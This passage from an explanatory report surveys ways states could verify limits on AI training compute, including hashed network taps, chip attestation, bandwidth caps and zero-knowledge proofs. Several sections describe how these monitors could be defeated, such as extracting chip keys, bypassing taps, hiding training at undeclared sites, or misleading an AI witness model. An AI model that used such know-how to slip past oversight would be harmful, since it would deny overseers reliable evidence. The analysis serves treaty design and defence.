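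Each state would have to trust the secretariat's staff, some of whom would come from its rival. After UNSCOM, a promise of neutrality won't be enough. The partners could lock the stored records with a key split between them, so that neither could open the records alone. For example, if the key were the digit 7, the American official could hold a random digit, such as 4, and the Chinese official would then hold 3. The key is the last digit of their sum. Either digit alone reveals nothing about the key, because it is consistent with all ten possible keys. The same method works for real keys, which are much longer.

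Joint locks protect records in storage but don't help once an official has read them. It is safer if the secretariat never receives the sensitive parts and deletes the rest on a fixed date. Daley also wants the inspected state to get auditable evidence of how the secretariat handled its information. States could set up such a body with existing tools, though not quickly. The organisation that inspects chemical weapons sites opened in 1997, four years after governments signed the convention that created it.

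### Sensors limited by design

The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly unarmed aircraft over each other's territory and take pictures. It limited cameras to a resolution of about 30 centimetres, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Radar images had to be ten times coarser. Every sensor had to be of a type that all members could buy. Experts from other countries examined each aircraft before it entered service, and officials from the observed country flew on board. Any member could obtain a copy of the pictures.

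This was demonstrable control in practice, because the observed state could examine the camera rather than trust the other side's restraint. But the treaty didn't end the argument about spying. When the United States withdrew in 2020, it complained that Russia had restricted some flights and appeared to be using pictures from other flights to plan strikes on American and European infrastructure. Russia left the following year.

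A sensor can reveal less than a camera and still show whether a state is complying. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked identical from outside, but the INF Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons with a detector, because their warheads were arranged differently. The paper argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. This is a serious problem for a ban on dangerous models, but less so for a limit on computing, which is a physical activity that uses power and takes time.

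Partners could limit an AI sensor similarly. They could look for the rhythm of training by measuring a whole data centre's power use twice a second, whereas researchers who clamped a probe to a single chip's cables took ten million readings a second. A meter built so that it can't exceed two readings a second would expose much less about the calculations. But Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone are weak evidence about hidden computing.

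Another physical limit, which Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising, restricts how much data can move in and out of a group of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other but only a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry a model's text but not the updates that chips exchange during training.

Suppose the outside link carries one megabyte a second. At the speed assumed earlier, 128 H100s running a model of 100 billion parameters produce about 63,000 tokens a second, or roughly a quarter of a megabyte, which fits easily within the link's capacity. To train the same model across several such groups, the chips would have to exchange an update for every parameter, which is about 200 gigabytes at two bytes each. One exchange would take more than two days, whereas large training runs normally make thousands a day. A single group could do about 4 ×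 10²³ FLOP in 90 days, one-fiftieth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

The monitor never needs to see code, but it does need physical access to check that nobody has run an extra cable. A data centre's owner may also not want its chips divided up in this way. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing technology would probably be enough. They also warn that training methods are getting better at spreading work across distant machines, so a link that is slow enough today may be too fast in a few years.

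### Signed evidence from chips

A partner could learn more from attestation, the signed evidence that Google DeepMind's pilot relied on, than from a meter. The chip signs each statement with a secret key, and the partner checks the signature without seeing the program's data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists claims that attestation might support, such as that a safety test ran and gave a certain result, that training didn't use a prohibited dataset, or that total computing stayed below a limit.

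A chip could also help prove where it is. Several servers in known places would each send it a message and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 4 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 600 kilometres from that server. This gives the chip's general location without a visit. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts the chip's key can sign replies from anywhere.

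Both sides have to trust the company that made the chip and installed its key, and trust that the chip's owner hasn't extracted that key. For a US-China agreement, the chip maker would often be American. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant chip today because its protected area is on the AI chip itself, while AMD's version mostly covers the ordinary processor beside it. The paper still rates the method as needing more research before a treaty body could rely on it.

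A separate device attached to the chip would let the partners choose their own supplier. In a design called FlexHEG, a secure processor next to an AI chip can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. The processor could compare the snapshots with the job the owner declared. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could probably be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Because the device can access so much information, secrecy depends on limiting what it can send out.

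A signed fingerprint shows which program ran, but somebody still has to decide whether that program was allowed. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) gives this job to an AI model inside a sealed part of a computer. The model examines the private code, answers agreed questions about it and releases a signed verdict, while a chain of hashes protects the record of the session. The most private version uses only small models that fit inside the sealed area. Both states would have to accept the model's judgement, and a clever programmer might be able to mislead the model.

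MIRI's *Summary* of its 2026 research describes a similar idea for enforcing limits on AI research, in which automated reviews call in a human only when necessary. This protects honest laboratories' secrets if false alarms are rare, but a laboratory whose legitimate work is often flagged would have to show people its code repeatedly.

### Proofs that leave out the data

With cryptography, one party can prove a statement to another without handing over the evidence for it. For example, a colour-blind man might hold a red ball and a green ball that look the same to him. A friend wants to prove that they differ without saying which is which. He puts the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess and would be right half the time, so her chance of being right 20 times in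 a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, he would be convinced that the balls differ but still wouldn't know which one is red.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone check a claim without learning anything about the hidden data beyond what the claim itself reveals. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an employer who needs to know that someone is fit to work at heights but doesn't need their medical record. Researchers have also applied the idea to nuclear warheads, to confirm that two objects are the same without revealing their physical characteristics.

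The claim has a standard form:

there exists w such that D(x, w) = 1

Here x is public, w is secret and D is an agreed calculation. For a training limit, x could be 10²⁵ FLOP and w the full log of a cluster's jobs. D would count the operations in each training job and output 1 only if every total was below x.

As it stands, this proves only that some log exists that passes the test, and a cheat could write one. D must also check that w matches evidence recorded at the machine when the jobs ran. The partners then have to trust the recording equipment, so the cryptography reduces the amount of hardware they must trust but does not eliminate it.

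The other difficulty is that producing such a proof usually takes far more computing than the original calculation, and training runs are already enormous. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, challenge recent analyses that judged the method promising but impractical at the largest scale. Until someone produces such a proof for a real training run of that size with a manageable amount of computing, a government drafting an agreement would be wise to plan without the method.

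### One declaration from the machine to the partner state

Suppose China operates a cluster of 30,000 H100s and declares at the end of the month that the cluster ran no training job above the limit, which is again 10²⁵ FLOP. At 40% utilisation the cluster can do about three times that in a month, so counting its chips isn't enough to verify the declaration.

Two proposals from 2026 suggest how the United States could check the declaration without relying on a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would put network taps on every wire that carries information between the cluster and the outside world. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a wider system that states could quickly add to existing data centres. Combined with Daley's secretariat,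 the process might work like this:

1. While jobs run, the taps turn all the traffic into hashes. A hash is a short number calculated from data. Changing the data changes the hash, but nobody can practically work backwards from the hash to the data.
2. The secretariat stores the hashes. The Chinese operator keeps the data.
3. At the end of the month, the operator submits a register of its jobs with the computing used by each.
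4. The secretariat picks some periods at random. The operator must send the data for those periods to a closed checking facility, where staff confirm that they match the stored hashes.
5. The facility re-runs that work and compares the results with the register.
6. The secretariat compares the verdicts with the chip count and power readings, then reports to Washington.

| Party | What it sees | What stays hidden from it |
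|---|---|---|
| Chinese operator | All jobs, data and models | Which periods the secretariat will choose |
| Closed checking facility | Code and data for the chosen periods | The rest of the month's work |
| Secretariat | Hashes, times, the job register, chip count, power readings and verdicts | Code, data and models |
| United States | Whether the declaration passed, and how often such checks fail | Everything else, unless the declaration fails |

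A limit this high needs only a few checks. If the month's chip time is divided into 10,000 blocks, a forbidden run would fill about a third of them, and the operator would have to disguise all of those as permitted work. If re-running a false block always exposes it, re-running ten random blocks has a 98% chance of finding at least one false block. The facility would then be re-running a thousandth of the cluster's work, which 30 similar chips could do in a month.

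A stricter limit on training would require the honest party to reveal more of its secrets. If the limit were a hundred times lower, the forbidden run would fill only about 33 blocks. The secretariat would then need some 1,200 checks to reach the same confidence, and China would have to hand over about an eighth of the month's work.

The closed facility is the most sensitive part of this system because real code and data enter it. *A System Overview* proposes securing it by repeating calculations, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the facility. For example, a machine from each country could do the same calculation, so a false result from one would not match the other's. The paper also proposes replacing this arrangement with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical.

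The secretariat could also infer when a laboratory was busy from the times of the hashes and the job register. To limit this, it could receive these records late and delete them early. A failed check is harder to handle, because the United States would want to know why it failed, and China might have an innocent explanation that was also secret.

Even a perfect result covers only one cluster, and the method Cankaya and colleagues propose doesn't cover undeclared computers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that monitors could mostly detect sites of 10,000 H100s or more if nobody tried to conceal them, but couldn't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if somebody did. China could therefore make an honest declaration about the cluster in this example and train the forbidden model somewhere else.

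### How ready are these methods?

Baker and colleagues based their six kinds of evidence, which they call layers, on existing research and 18 expert interviews. They think a full version of any layer could check compliance by itself, and that combining several would compensate for errors in individual layers.

| Layer | In its favour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Could leave the smallest margin of error | Suppliers may be untrusted, and insecure chips may need replacing |
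| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Can be added to existing chips | Probably need a separate trusted cluster to analyse the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple and ready to use | Depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
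| National intelligence | May work without the other side's consent | Outsiders can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues say that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work could give some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that the chips, taps and sensors need much more research. Their list of things to develop includes a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design, small clusters that both sides can guard, and server cases that show when someone has opened them. They give no dates for this work.

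Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install security cameras immediately, but that most of the other methods they studied need years of research. They remain hopeful because more access can often replace missing technology. For example, a state that lets inspectors walk around a data centre doesn't need a chip that can prove its own location.

The verification methods that are ready soonest are awkward for a state worried about spying, because they tend to be the hardest to filter. Inspectors, interviewed engineers and whistleblowers all know things that have nothing to do with the agreement, and no device can limit what they repeat. The methods that would reveal least, such as zero-knowledge proofs, are furthest from use. If the research goes well, an agreement signed in ten years would expose less than one signed next year.

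Both reviews report expert judgement about systems that mostly don't exist, so their estimates are rough. About two years ago, Scher and Thiergart estimated that an attached device would take less than two years, but they assumed that somebody would do the work. In June 2026, Cankaya and colleagues still listed tamper-proof enclosures and chips that monitor memory traffic as proposals. The field is at least growing. In May, the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers to discuss how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

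### Better analysis of the same data

Daley's worry that better monitoring tools can also be better tools for spying goes back to Vaynman, who assessed several new technologies for monitoring and rated AI poorly. AI could process much more information, but states keep their algorithms secret, so the inspected state has little idea what it is revealing.

In 2016 Russia wanted to replace film with digital cameras on its flights over the United States under the Open Skies Treaty. The resolution limit stayed the same, but the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency warned Congress that processing the digital pictures would give Russia valuable intelligence on bases, ports and infrastructure. Supporters of the treaty replied that anyone could already buy similar pictures from commercial satellites.

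Limiting what the monitor collects, rather than how it may analyse the data, would partly solve this problem. No future AI can recover a laboratory's code from a statement that the laboratory passed, or ten million readings a second from a meter that took two. Vaynman's argument supports this approach. She notes that well-known and even outdated equipment makes it easier for both sides to understand the risk, so an old meter might suit a treaty better than a new one.

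This works less well for records that have to be detailed, such as a job register or an archive of timestamped hashes. The secretariat could keep only what it needs to settle a dispute, and only for as long as a dispute is likely. But deleting records early may destroy evidence of cheating that a better detection method would have found later.

The state doing the monitoring has secrets too. To convince China that an American detector records only what the treaty allows, the United States might have to explain how it works. China would then learn how good American detectors are and perhaps how to fool them. Daley suggests that a panel of cleared or jointly trusted experts could test such tools, keep the methods secret and publish the conclusions with their margins of error.

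### Physical control and sabotage

A government that hosts the hardware can open it in private, and it has time, tools and better engineers than an ordinary thief. It might alter a sensor's readings, remove a key from a chip or bypass a tap. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips, even with their security features switched on, are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

A partner that supplies a monitoring device could also plant a backdoor in it to steal data or interfere with the host's machines. Some designs would make interference easier. If an enclosure destroys its chip when it detects tampering, a partner that found a way to trigger it could destroy the chip. A partner could use a device that cuts a chip's connections to stop a rival's computing in a crisis. Baker and colleagues urge caution about any verification tool that can also enforce rules. A tap that can only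 monitor traffic and calculate hashes is a smaller risk to the host than a processor that can control the chip.

Open designs make a backdoor easier to find, but a published design doesn't prove that the actual device matches it. The partners could make 100 devices, let each side choose 20 at random to take apart, and install the rest. If someone had altered 10 of the 100, one side's sample would have a 90% chance of containing at least one altered device. If someone had altered only one, the chance would be 20%. Sampling therefore protects well against widespread tampering but would probably miss a single altered device installed where it matters most.

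Inspection has to continue after installation. Staff from both countries could seal the equipment together, watch it with cameras that each side has examined, and return at short notice to check the seals. This is easier at a small shared site than in dozens of commercial data centres, and easiest at the closed checking facility, which needs only a few chips if the limit is high.

Independent layers would catch some of what this misses. If three layers each miss 30% of violations and fail independently, only 2.7% of violations get past all three. But if there is also a 10% chance that the host has found one weakness that defeats all three, perhaps because they share a supplier or send their data through the same room, the combined miss rate rises to about 12%. The partners would gain more by buying their meters, taps and enclosures from different makers in different countries than by adding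 a fourth device from the same factory.
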